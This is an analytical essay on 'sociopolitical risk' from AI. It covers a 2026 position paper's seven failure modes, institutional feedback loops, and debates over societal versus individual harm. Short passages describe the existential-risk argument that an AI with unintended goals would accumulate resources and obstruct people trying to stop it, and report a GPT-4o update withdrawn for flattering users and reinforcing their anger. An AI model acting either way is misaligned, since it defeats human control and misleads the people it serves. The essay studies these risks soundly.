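# Sociopolitical risk from AI, and how it differs from harm to individuals and from existential risk

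## Three kinds of AI risk and the terms used to describe them

Writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often concerns either harm to particular people, such as fraud, harassment and discrimination, or existential risk, the possibility that AI might end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Sociopolitical risk is a proposed third category. It covers damage to a society's ability to form shared judgments and to act on them through accountable institutions, such as courts, agencies and elections. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the label and argued for treating this risk separately. Other researchers use the terms societal, structural or systemic risk for similar ideas.

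### Three cases

On 14 May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from a man who said he had her daughter. Then she heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising. Del Mastro (2026) told a US Senate committee in *The Worst Day of My Life* that the man kept her on the phone for about five and a half hours and sent her and her husband from shop to shop. They wired him $5,400 in four payments before they reached their daughter, who was at work. Del Mastro does not say how the callers produced the voice. *The AI Deception Machine*, the U.S. Senate Committee on Aging's hearing notice, lists her as the victim of an AI-enabled scam, while Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, says only that AI was suspected. Voice cloning is the likely explanation because it is easy. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection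 regulator, a scammer needs only a voice-cloning program and a short audio clip, which he could take from something the family had posted online.

The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Although the total is large, this is individual-level harm, meaning harm to identifiable people, because an official could in principle list everyone who lost money.

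Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and pensions, face a problem with no list of individual victims. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that their caseload rose 55% in 2025, and that the courts attribute most of the rise to AI-generated claims. A person who thinks the state has miscalculated a benefit has the right to go to court, and a chatbot that helps with the paperwork is useful to them. But judges have limited time, so each additional claim lengthens the wait for everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Elected representatives face a similar problem. About half the emails to one British MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, which relays reporting by The Guardian.

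It is less certain than those figures suggest how much of the extra work is due to AI. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) describes record backlogs in British tribunals that hear administrative appeals, but treats AI's role as an open question. Schmitz and colleagues charted submissions to twelve government services where officials or reputable secondary sources had blamed AI for a surge, and only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define their category with a more extreme, hypothetical case in which a million coherent submissions, all within the rules, reach an agency that cannot process them.

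A permanent loss of human control over an AI system, the form that worries researchers on existential risk, is also hypothetical so far. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise the usual argument in *What Is AI Safety?*. As AI systems become more capable, they also become better at pursuing distant goals through long sequences of actions without supervision. Training may leave a system with a goal its developers did not intend. Resources help with almost any goal, so the system would tend to accumulate them, and people who tried to stop it would be in its way. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a short consensus paper co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others, lists an irreversible loss of human control separately from large-scale social harms and malicious uses. The distinction between these kinds of danger is therefore older than the label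 "sociopolitical".

The cases differ in cause as well as size. A criminal cheated Del Mastro and her husband, and the loss fell on two identifiable people. A court's caseload can grow beyond what its judges can handle even if nobody breaks a law and the software works exactly as its makers intended. A permanent loss of control would begin with a fault in the AI system's own goals, and nobody could correct it afterwards.

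### Harm and risk

Many later writers start from the account of harm that the philosopher Joel Feinberg gave in *Harm to Others* (1984). Feinberg defined harm as a setback to an interest, and a person has an interest in anything they have a stake in, such as savings, health, reputation or a fair hearing. For criminal law, he narrowed this to setbacks that also wrong the person. Del Mastro's case meets both definitions because she lost money and spent hours in terror, and someone wronged her.

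The account is harder to apply to the courts. A claimant whose hearing is delayed by six months suffers a setback in the ordinary sense, though no one may have wronged her. The delay may also set back the public's shared interest in having courts that work. People dispute whether that shared interest is anything more than the interests of all the claimants, and much of the case for a separate category depends on the answer.

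Risk is harm that may happen, weighed by how likely it is and how severe it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines it in those terms, as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the simplest version one multiplies the two:

expected harm = probability × severity

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,400 has an expected cost of $5.40. An insurer can calculate this for fraud because there are past losses to count, but there are no past cases of a permanent loss of control. If one researcher puts the chance at one in ten and another at one in ten thousand, their estimates of the risk differ a thousandfold even if they agree on how bad the outcome would be. For a court flooded with claims, the difficulty is in measuring how bad the harm is. Anyone can count the claims and measure the delay, but there is no agreed unit for the loss when a public body can no longer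 take in what people tell it.

Not every field uses these terms this way. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts legal, policy and actuarial work, which relies on measurable quantities and predictive models, with critical social science, which also studies the consequences of identifying and managing risks. Some disagreements about AI risk come from this difference. For example, a lawyer may ask how likely a harm is, while a sociologist studying the same problem asks who decided what to count.

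### Existential risk

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term, defined an existential risk in 2002 as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under both definitions, an existential catastrophe can leave people alive, as in a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that no one could ever overthrow.

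Both definitions require the damage to be permanent. A war or dictatorship from which a society can recover is therefore not an existential catastrophe, however many people it kills. Losing control over an AI system is not one either if engineers can regain control. If AI-written claims overwhelmed the courts for ten years and the courts then recovered, the damage would be serious but not existential.

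*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a later draft of a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, identifies two kinds of existential risk scenario in the literature, one sudden and one gradual. In the sudden kind, an AI system pursues goals incompatible with human survival, or someone uses AI for a catastrophic attack, for instance with a biological weapon. In the gradual kind, called gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Slowly losing influence over the state looks a good deal like sociopolitical risk, so the boundary between sociopolitical and existential risk is much less clear for gradual disempowerment than for the sudden scenarios.

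### General-purpose AI and its safeguards

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, whereas a tool such as a voice-cloning program may be much narrower. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. One model can explain a benefits rule, draft an appeal against a decision and translate the reply. Agents can also carry out steps on the user's behalf, such as searching for a form and filling it in. Sociopolitical risk, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define it, concerns general-purpose systems because they make it easier to produce text, argument, persuasion and administrative action all at once.

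Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers, users or society intend. These groups can want different things. For example, a model that writes the strongest possible legal claim for a user does what that user intends, regardless of how the claim affects the court that has to read it.

Developers also rely on model-level safeguards, which are protections built into or around one model. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that this works because people can judge a good answer to a complex task more easily than they can write one. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to help. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) gives the example of refusing to help build a bomb. A filter is software that checks what goes into or comes out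 of a model and blocks whatever breaks the rules. Many emerging practices for managing AI risk concentrate on testing models and on safeguards for their inputs and outputs, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*.

System-level measures are those taken outside the model, such as a court's filing rules. Another example is the FTC's advice to people who get a distressed call from a relative, which is to distrust the voice and verify the story by phoning the person who supposedly called. Refusals could also help against voice fraud, since a cloning service could decline to copy a voice without proof of consent. It is harder to see how a refusal or a filter would help the German courts, because a claimant's honest request for help with an appeal contains nothing to refuse.

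### The 2026 position paper

A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments. This one went through several versions within a few months, and they do not all make the same claim. Several of its authors belong to the EuroSafeAI Lab, which also lists an earlier report from 2025, *Socio-Political Risks of AI*.

In the preprint of 23 February 2026, David Guzman Piedrahita, Zhijing Jin and twelve co-authors describe six ways in which AI could make institutions fail. They assume that the AI systems are aligned with both their users' intentions and human values, and argue that sociopolitical risks would persist even if researchers solved the alignment problem. They also argue that safeguards on individual models cannot adequately mitigate these risks.

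By the working draft of 25 March, the list had grown to twenty-eight authors. The newcomers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Stuart Russell, who had also signed the 2023 consensus paper. The draft, now titled *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, added a seventh failure mode, the concentration of power, and took a more qualified position on alignment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues now held that model-level safeguards can reduce the individual harms that contribute to sociopolitical risk, but do not by themselves address the aggregate effect, which arises only from many uses together. They added that some alignment methods contribute to the problem. For example, training a model to please its users can lead it to confirm whatever they already believe.

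The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, returns to the February title with a small change. The full title is now *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies: The Case for Sociopolitical Risk*. Its abstract distinguishes sociopolitical risks, which come from widespread deployment, from model-level harms such as toxicity and bias, which come from individual outputs. It also distinguishes them from existential risks, which involve loss of control or the complete automation of labour, because sociopolitical risks appear with current AI, which assists people more than it replaces them. The March draft is the most defensible of the three versions on alignment, because it allows that some of these risks depend on how developers train their models. The February claim is simpler and easier to test, since one clear case in which better training removed such a risk would count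 against it.

Several parts of the idea appeared in earlier work. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes incentives and relations between actors. The usual division into accidents and misuse leaves this risk out. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in 2021 that AI can cause societal harm, meaning harm to an interest of society at large, such as the rule of law. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks includes harms that many separate systems cause together and for which no single actor bears the main responsibility. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists the erosion of democratic processes, discrimination and loss of control as "systemic" risks. Terren (2025) made the point in *Beyond Safe Models* that a well-aligned model can still cause harm in a system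 unprepared for it, a year before the position paper made the same point in its title.

Some researchers doubt that the field needs more boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, of any size. They object that people in the field often treat work on bias, misinformation and distortions of the democratic process as marginal and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. They want researchers and governments to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions. A third category can meet that objection only if its harms arise differently from the others and call for different remedies.

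Three questions follow. The first is whether sociopolitical risk is distinct, or a new name for many individual harms or for the early stages of existential risk. The second is whether safeguards on individual models can address it, which the March draft partly accepts and the February draft denies. The third is how other researchers, and the lawmakers who must write enforceable rules, classify these risks.

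## What counts as a sociopolitical risk

Sociopolitical risks threaten people's capacity to form shared judgments and act on them through accountable institutions, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call collective self-determination in their March draft. Its social component is the ability of people and groups to form, contest and revise beliefs and preferences without systematic distortion. Its political component is the ability of institutions to register what people think and want, turn it into decisions, and answer for the results. A risk is sociopolitical if it degrades either component or weakens the connection between them.

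Suppose a health authority is deciding whether to close a town's hospital. Residents need to find out what closure would mean, argue about it and sometimes change their minds. The authority needs to hear them, decide, and defend its decision to people who can appeal against it or vote its members out. Either side can fail on its own. Communication between them can also fail even when both do their part. For example, residents might reach a well-informed view and the authority might deliberate carefully, but the letters it receives misrepresent what residents think.

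This definition identifies sociopolitical risks by what they damage. The paper's claim that such risks come from widespread deployment, and not from individual outputs, is about their cause. Most of the paper's examples meet both conditions. A few cases meet only one, and whether they count as sociopolitical risks depends on whether the claim about cause is part of the definition or just describes the typical case.

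### Institutions as a feedback loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat institutions as systems that process information in a three-stage loop. During input, people send demands, preferences and information by voting, petitioning, protesting, suing, commenting on proposed rules or dealing with a public office. During processing, legislators, judges and officials sort these messages and reach decisions. During feedback, the institution announces and explains its decision, and people use what they learn to challenge it or choose their next demand. If the health authority closed the hospital without giving reasons, residents would not know what to dispute, and their next letters would be less useful to the authority.

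The loop comes from two political scientists, David Easton and Karl Deutsch, who adapted it from the study of control systems. *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (Easton, 1957) presents an early version, meant only to orient later theory. Easton then spent years building that theory, which Eugene Miller's *David Easton's Political Theory* (1971) summarises and criticises. In Easton's account, a political system converts demands and support into binding decisions. Demands are proposals that the authorities should act, and support is whatever people do or feel that keeps the system going. People respond to the decisions, news of their response reaches the authorities, and the authorities decide again.

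Easton also described how the loop breaks down. "Volume stress" occurs when more demands arrive than the system can convert into decisions, and "content stress" when the demands are so complicated that each takes too long to process. As Miller explains, either can stop a government from satisfying people even if it has the will and the resources. The German social courts' trouble with AI-written claims is therefore a new instance of a problem Easton had described by 1965. According to Easton, a system can respond by increasing its capacity or by reducing the number of demands through gatekeepers, people whose position lets them decide which private wants become public demands.

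Deutsch compared governing to steering a ship. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes the four quantities that Deutsch thought good steering depends on. Load is the amount and speed of change a government must cope with. Lag is the time between receiving information and acting on it. Gain is the size of each correction, and lead is how far ahead the government can predict accurately. Success becomes less likely as load and lag grow, and more likely as lead grows. Larger corrections help up to a point, after which they can make matters worse.

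Load and lag are easy to see in a court. Suppose its judges can decide 1,000 cases a month and 1,100 arrive. The backlog grows by 100 cases a month, so after five years 6,000 are waiting and a new claimant waits six months longer than before. Even a modest excess of cases can cause long delays if it lasts and nobody hires more judges.

One limit of the model, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, is that real institutional work often spans more than one stage. A more serious doubt is whether poor information flow is the main problem. In *When politics dams feedback*, the political scientist Margaret Levi discusses bureaucracies caught in a tangle of accumulated regulations, and thinks better communication and feedback loops are unlikely to be the solution. Someone has to clear away the rules. Even when a diagram of the loop shows where a message stops, it doesn't show who benefits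 from stopping it.

### The seven failure modes

The March draft describes seven ways AI could disrupt the loop. Two affect public beliefs, two affect processing, and two affect authority and accountability. The seventh, power concentration, affects every stage.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on fewer ideas | Input |
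| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants agree with their users, whose views become harder to revise | Input |
| Congested bureaucracy | Public bodies receive more submissions than their staff can read | Processing |
| Epistemic flood | Producing plausible content becomes much cheaper than checking it | Processing |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached an official or corporate decision | Between processing and feedback |
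| Normative centralisation | Governments buy AI models that come with their developers' values | Between processing and feedback |
| Power concentration | Institutions come to depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | All stages |

Some of these fit the loop better than others. Congested bureaucracy is close to Easton's volume stress. An epistemic flood mainly affects journalists and online platforms, so it belongs under processing only if "institution" covers much more than public bodies. The authors argue that the two belief problems can happen at once, though they seem contradictory because one makes people more alike and the other hardens their differences. A model may give everyone similar phrases and arguments while confirming each user's existing opinion. The authors believe all seven problems are already visible to some degree.

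### A comment process with perfect identity checks

When a US agency proposes a regulation, it usually has to invite public comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine an agency that can verify who sends each comment, so every comment comes from a real person entitled to make it and nobody can pose as many people.

Officials still have to work out how much the public knows and cares. According to the draft, institutions often rely on rough signs, such as the number of comments and how coherent, well written and carefully argued they are. These signs are useful only because good comments take effort to write. Once most people have an AI model write for them, someone who has barely heard of a proposal can send a comment as polished as one from someone who has studied it closely.

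An invented example shows how large the error could be, even if nobody lies and the identity check works perfectly. Suppose a rule affects 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 care deeply and 9,000 care a little. A good letter takes an evening to write, so 60% of those who care deeply send one, but only 2% of the rest do. The agency receives 780 letters, 77% of them from people who care deeply. Then a chatbot cuts the work to two minutes. Now 80% of those who care deeply write, but so do 40% of the rest, and the agency receives 4,400 letters, only 18% of them from people who care deeply. An official who still assumes that three in four letters come from people who care deeply will conclude that there are about 3,300 such people, more than three times the true number.

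The February preprint, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, used a weaker example, in which one citizen overwhelms an agency with thousands of generated comments. A limit of one comment per verified person would solve that problem but would not stop the misleading letters in the March example, so the March example is better evidence that the problem can lie outside any single submission.

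How much the agency loses depends on what it wants from the comments. If officials read them only for facts and arguments, they lose little, because a good argument is still good if a machine drafted it. If they want to know how strongly people feel, they could survey a random sample. Fluent writing was never a fair measure of conviction, because it partly reflects education. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter in which Sharoff argues that public deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and style of argument.

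### How the definition changed between February and March

The February definition of collective self-determination was a society's capacity to articulate its own interests and realise them through accountable institutions. The political component consisted of the mechanisms that combine people's preferences into binding decisions. The March wording also requires that people form their beliefs without systematic distortion and that institutions answer for results. It replaces "interests" with "judgments", which is an improvement. A town may have no single interest in where its hospital should stand, since some residents will live far from any site, but it can still reach a judgment that most residents accept.

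The bigger change concerns alignment. The February assumption of fully aligned models isolates the harms that would remain even if developers did their job perfectly. But it also decides in advance whether safeguards on models can be enough, because any harm that remains under this assumption is one that safe models cannot prevent.

The assumption also conflicts with an example of belief reinforcement in the preprint itself. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI found that the model validated users in ways that could reinforce their anger or encourage impulsive acts. It is hard to call such a model aligned with human values, and OpenAI treated the behaviour as a fault.

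The March draft drops the assumption, so the definition can also cover deliberate misuse of safety methods. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, researchers at LMU, point out that the techniques that make a model refuse dangerous requests can also suppress legitimate questions about history or politics. Under the March definition, such censorship counts as damage to the social component, whether or not the model is said to serve human values. The February definition would arguably have excluded it, because a model that hides history from its users does not serve human values.

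The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, returns to the February wording but omits "accountable", perhaps only for brevity. Taken literally, this would mean that an efficient dictatorship counts as healthy as long as it delivers what people want. The March wording is the fairest one to test.

### Hard cases

A single fake recording released the night before a close election could change who wins. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, robocalls using a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in the state and urged them to save their vote for November. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite a crude fake video from March 2022 in which President Zelenskyy appeared to call for surrender. Observers quickly exposed it, but the Ukrainian government still had to take time to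 refute it in the first weeks of the invasion.

The definition does not settle this case. The recording distorts what voters believe and puts the wrong candidate in office, which is the kind of harm the definition covers. But the harm comes from one output, whereas the paper attributes sociopolitical risks to patterns of deployment. It is better to count the case, because it would be strange for a category about self-government to exclude a stolen election just because a single file caused it. Counting it weakens the paper's wider argument, however. The paper accepts that a model that refuses to produce deceptive impersonations would prevent the most blatant attacks, so an ordinary safeguard on a model could address at least one sociopolitical risk.

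Suppose a chatbot helps thousands of poor citizens claim benefits they are legally entitled to, and the office handling the claims falls a year behind. Read literally, the definition makes this a sociopolitical risk, because a loss in either component is enough and the office can no longer decide in time. But the input stage improves, because people the state used to ignore can now make themselves heard. The definition has no rule for weighing this gain against the loss.

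It also contains no baseline. Before the chatbot, the office kept up with its work partly because people with good claims gave up. In Easton's terms, the difficulty of the forms was a gatekeeper, and the chatbot let people past it. One can blame the delay on the surge of claims or on a legislature that granted a benefit but funded too few staff to administer it. The paper does warn that stricter filing rules, the obvious remedy for congestion, would most hurt the citizens with the fewest resources.

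*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) endorses a distinction by Lazar and Manuali, who would keep language models away from formal democratic processes but use them where citizens look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. A claim for state benefits does not fit neatly on either side, because it goes through a formal procedure and is also how an ordinary person holds the state to its promises.

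**Mass unemployment** is not in itself sociopolitical under this definition. If AI put a tenth of the workforce out of work, and parliament debated the matter, raised taxes and paid for retraining, the damage would be enormous, but institutions would still be responding to it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* similarly lists economic disruption and the erosion of democracy as separate categories. Unemployment becomes sociopolitical when it deprives people of the means to make institutions respond, for instance because the state no longer depends on their taxes and labour. In practice this boundary would be hard to observe, because a government can stop listening to unemployed people long before anyone can prove that it has.

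AI can help a government watch and control its people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared six AI systems, including number-plate readers from the US company Flock Safety and vans with live facial recognition, across ten stages of each system's life. It found that fragmented systems can contribute to authoritarianism just as centralised ones can, and that their decentralisation lets them escape oversight. The spread of such systems in a country with working courts and elections easily fits the definition of a sociopolitical risk, because it makes officials harder to hold to account.

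Dictatorships are a less clear case. Their institutions never answered to the public, so AI cannot make them less accountable. The social component still applies, because people under a dictatorship form opinions, share them with friends and change their minds, and automated surveillance or censorship can make all of this harder. Whether the political component applies depends on what "capacity" means. If it means what a society can do today, a dictatorship has no political capacity to lose. If it includes what a society could achieve, then AI that removes the last chance of reform does severe damage. The second meaning is more plausible, but the paper does not specify which one it uses.

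The definition can apply to an institution that the wealthy have already captured. The authors accept that organised and well-funded groups have long had an advantage in dealing with public bodies. They argue that AI can intensify such inequalities, not that it creates them. For example, a city rent board might hear mostly from landlords' lawyers. If landlords use AI to send ten times as many filings and crowd out the few tenants who write, the board becomes even less responsive, and the definition clearly applies.

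If tenants instead use AI to write as well as the lawyers do, and the board is overwhelmed, it is unclear whether this counts as degradation. The board has lost some of its ability to process input, but it had used that ability mainly on behalf of one side. Calling the loss a degradation assumes that the board worked well before. As with the benefits office, we need to know what a good institution would have done, and we can't learn that by comparing the board with how it performed last year.

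### Is the category too broad?

A critic could object that the definition covers almost anything, so a regulator who had to prevent every such risk would not know where to begin. The definition sets no minimum severity, and any technology that affects what people believe or how they deal with the state could weaken one component a little. Television changed political debate, for example, and the photocopier made it cheaper to send a thousand letters. The seven failure modes include flattering chatbots, slow benefits offices, trade secrets and the market for computer chips.

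The objection holds for the bare definition, but the loop can narrow it by requiring anyone who alleges a sociopolitical risk to name an institution, the stage at which AI interferes with it, and something the institution would then do measurably worse. "AI threatens democracy" does not meet this requirement, but "AI-written claims will add six months to the wait for a hearing in this court" does, and it could turn out to be false. The authors take a step toward this kind of claim by proposing simulations to find, for example, the volume at which a comment system can no longer separate useful comments from noise.

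Belief homogenisation and normative centralisation are harder to narrow in this way, because no public body counts the ideas missing from a debate as courts count the cases they decide. Excluding these risks because they are hard to measure would be a mistake. They need a different kind of evidence, and claims about them deserve less confidence until researchers find it.

### Does the definition presuppose democracy?

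To a large extent it does, because it requires people to be free to contest beliefs and institutions to answer for their decisions. A government that rejects both ideals will not accept that losing them is a harm. The emphasis on shared judgments may also seem to require too much agreement, since people in healthy democracies often disagree. A weaker reading avoids that problem by requiring only that people agree on enough facts to argue about the same subject and accept the procedure for settling it.

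Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take the loop from Easton and add a democratic standard of their own. Easton wanted a theory that would apply to every political system, and its test of success is whether the system persists. As Miller describes it, a system that is losing support may teach people an ideology, require them to attend ceremonies, or threaten them. A regime that used AI to censor its critics and so lasted another thirty years would have coped well with stress in Easton's sense, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would regard those thirty years as a disaster.

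This is reasonable, since one cannot describe harm without some view of what is worth protecting. Easton himself moved towards that position in his 1969 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, where he urged colleagues to examine the values behind their research, which he thought had kept them from anticipating the crises of the time. The practical drawback is that international agreement becomes harder. Nearly every government wants to stop fraud and to keep control of its AI systems, so rivals could sign an agreement on either, but far fewer governments would sign one to protect accountable institutions.

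## Whether harm to society is more than the sum of harms to individuals

Sociopolitical risk is a distinct kind of risk only if a list of everyone AI has harmed, and what each person lost, would leave out some of the harm. Smuha (2021) argues in *Beyond the individual* that it would. She adopts Feinberg's narrower definition of harm, a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest is set back.

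### Individual, collective and societal harm

Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour, and it leads them to arrest the wrong man. He suffers individual harm. If the system leads to similar treatment of other people of colour, the collective harm is the sum of what each person suffers. Smuha thinks the system also causes societal harm, because it damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. People of any colour share that interest, even if the system never scans their faces.

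LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) adopts the same three categories. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) instead sorts harms from algorithms into four types, including loss of liberty, and argues that every type has both individual and societal forms. On that view, the wrongful arrest and the damage to equal treatment are two forms of one harm. Smuha agrees that the kinds of harm are connected, but thinks each needs its own assessment.

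Her second example is the manipulation of voters. A company collects personal data, builds psychological profiles and sends people political messages designed to influence them, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data. Data protection law gives people some control over their own data, but someone who agrees to share it has largely given up that protection. People who never agreed will also live under whatever government the manipulated voters elect. A company can also use what it learns from one person's data to target someone else who shared nothing. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* compares data to carbon dioxide for this reason and calls us "prisoners of other people's consent".

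In the third example, officials use AI to allocate benefits, detect tax fraud or estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Translating the law into software involves choices that often stay hidden. The official who signs the decision may not be able to tell whether the system's answer is justified, and when there is a large backlog, checking it properly looks like delay. An applicant who wrongly loses a benefit suffers individual harm and may be able to appeal. But if officials can no longer answer for the legality of their decisions, this weakens the rule of law, which also harms people who have never applied for anything.

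### Why individual remedies fail

European law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often don't. The knowledge gap problem is that people may not know a system has affected them, or may be unable to prove it. The threshold problem is that a lawsuit can cost far more than the person lost. The egocentrism problem is that people consent to a practice because they get something from it, such as a free service, and so give up their grounds for complaint. The term "egocentrism" is harsh, since many of these people don't know what their consent will lead to.

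Individual rights can protect a shared interest. In 2020 a Dutch court relied on the right to privacy when it ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. EU data protection law also lets some organisations complain on people's behalf, though they must show that someone's rights were infringed.

The three problems explain why victims don't sue, but they don't show that harm to society is separate from harm to individuals. If a bank overcharges a million customers by one euro each, few will notice and none will hire a lawyer, but the harm is still the sum of a million small losses.

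Smuha also observes that societal harm often appears long after people start using a system, when it is hard to trace the cause, and that it tends to accumulate from widespread or repeated use, so a single use may look harmless. Smuha adds that so many people contribute to the harm that it is hard to hold anyone responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Suppose a benefits office refuses too many valid claims. The fault may lie in one of several software components from different suppliers, or with the staff who chose the system, entered the data or approved the refusals. If dozens of offices exchange data, the error may have started in another office, or there may be no single error.

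### The argument and the individualist objection

Smuha's case for treating societal harm as a separate kind has five steps.

1. A harm is a wrongful setback to an interest.
2. Everyone in a society has an interest in equal treatment, fair elections and lawful government.
3. That interest differs from each person's interest in not suffering discrimination, manipulation or an unlawful decision herself.
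4. AI can wrongfully set back the shared interest even for people whom no system has assessed or targeted.
5. A complete list of harms to the people whom AI systems have assessed or targeted therefore leaves some harm out.

An individualist, who believes that only people can be harmed, can accept all five steps. If everyone has the shared interest, then damage to it is damage to people, and more people must be counted as harmed. Smuha's wording fits both this reading and one in which society itself is harmed. She describes the interest in equality as one that individuals share, but she also describes societal interests as belonging to society and exceeding the sum of individual interests. In a footnote she refers to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought of society as an entity in its own right.

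The individualist has good reason to resist the stronger reading. A court feels nothing, and if people could settle every dispute just as fairly and quickly without it, nobody would be worse off. Treating society as a victim separate from its members is also politically dangerous. Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* discusses the British judge Patrick Devlin, who defended laws against private immorality on the ground that it could harm society. In the debate over his view, "harm to society" served as a reason to punish gay men who had harmed no one. But public harm need not have this meaning. In Feinberg's *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (1987), the liberal who rejects Devlin's view still thinks that criminal law should prevent public harms as well as private ones.

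Even if harm to society is only the sum of harms to individuals, each person's share may be too small for anyone to complain about. Suppose a country of ten million people adopts a careless system for public decisions, and each person loses legal protection worth two euros. The total is twenty million euros, but no one would go to court over two euros. Some of the loss would leave no record. A tenant who never sues is still safer because her landlord knows she could. If the courts become unreliable, he may treat her worse without any case reaching a judge.

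These losses are also hard to repair one person at a time. A bank could refund Del Mastro's $5,400 without doing anything for other victims of fraud, but nobody can give one voter a fair election without holding it again for everyone. An individualist can accept this too, because many people can share a loss without society being a further victim.

Smuha's argument therefore succeeds in its weaker form. Societal harm may be a sum of harms to people, but it includes harms to people the system never dealt with, and nobody can calculate it by adding up complaints, which justifies looking for different remedies. The argument does not show that institutions have interests of their own, but the case for a separate category of risk does not depend on their having any.

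### Whether one contribution makes a difference

The philosopher Derek Parfit's case of the "harmless torturers" shows how small contributions can add up to something terrible. At first, each of a thousand torturers inflicts severe pain on one victim. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of a thousand machines, one per victim. When all of them have pressed their buttons, every victim is in the same severe pain as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”*, quotes the case and thinks it applies to many situations.

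After the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, many people suffered effects that were supposedly painless and imperceptible but still slightly harmful. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) asks whether we may ignore acts that affect many people in this way.

Parfit's case shows that someone who judged each torturer's act separately, by whether it noticeably hurt anyone, would approve all thousand acts. It does not reveal a harm beyond what individuals suffer, because the victims know that they are in pain.

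Philosophers disagree about whether each torturer makes a difference. The question matters most to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If one act makes no difference to the result, they seem to have no reason to object to it.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that every such case contains at least one threshold where a single act matters. His main example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy has a one-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed:

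1/25 × 25 = 1

In the torturers case, Kagan imagines asking a victim at every setting, "Are you in pain?" The answer is no with no switches turned and yes with a thousand turned. If no step changed how the victim felt, the answer could never change, so at least one step must make a difference. The victim might not notice that difference by comparing the two neighbouring settings directly, but might notice that only one of them feels the same as no current.

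Julia Nefsky has criticised this argument for more than a decade. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her doubts about relying on expected value when an act has only a tiny chance of mattering, or a chance of making only a tiny difference. It also describes an argument she takes from Mark Budolfson, that supply chains have buffers, such as spare stock, and a buyer who knows about them may have good reason to think that sales are far from a threshold. The average effect would then overstate the expected effect of her purchase. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) develops the case against the expected-value answer. Kagan accepts a version of the point, agreeing that if you knew exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today, your purchase would be the 67th and would change nothing.

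Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky found serious gaps in Kagan's reasoning but did not show that Kagan's conclusion was false. According to Gunnemyr, the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case, but people may not be able to perceive it. If only perceptible differences count morally, an act can cross the threshold without doing any harm that matters morally.

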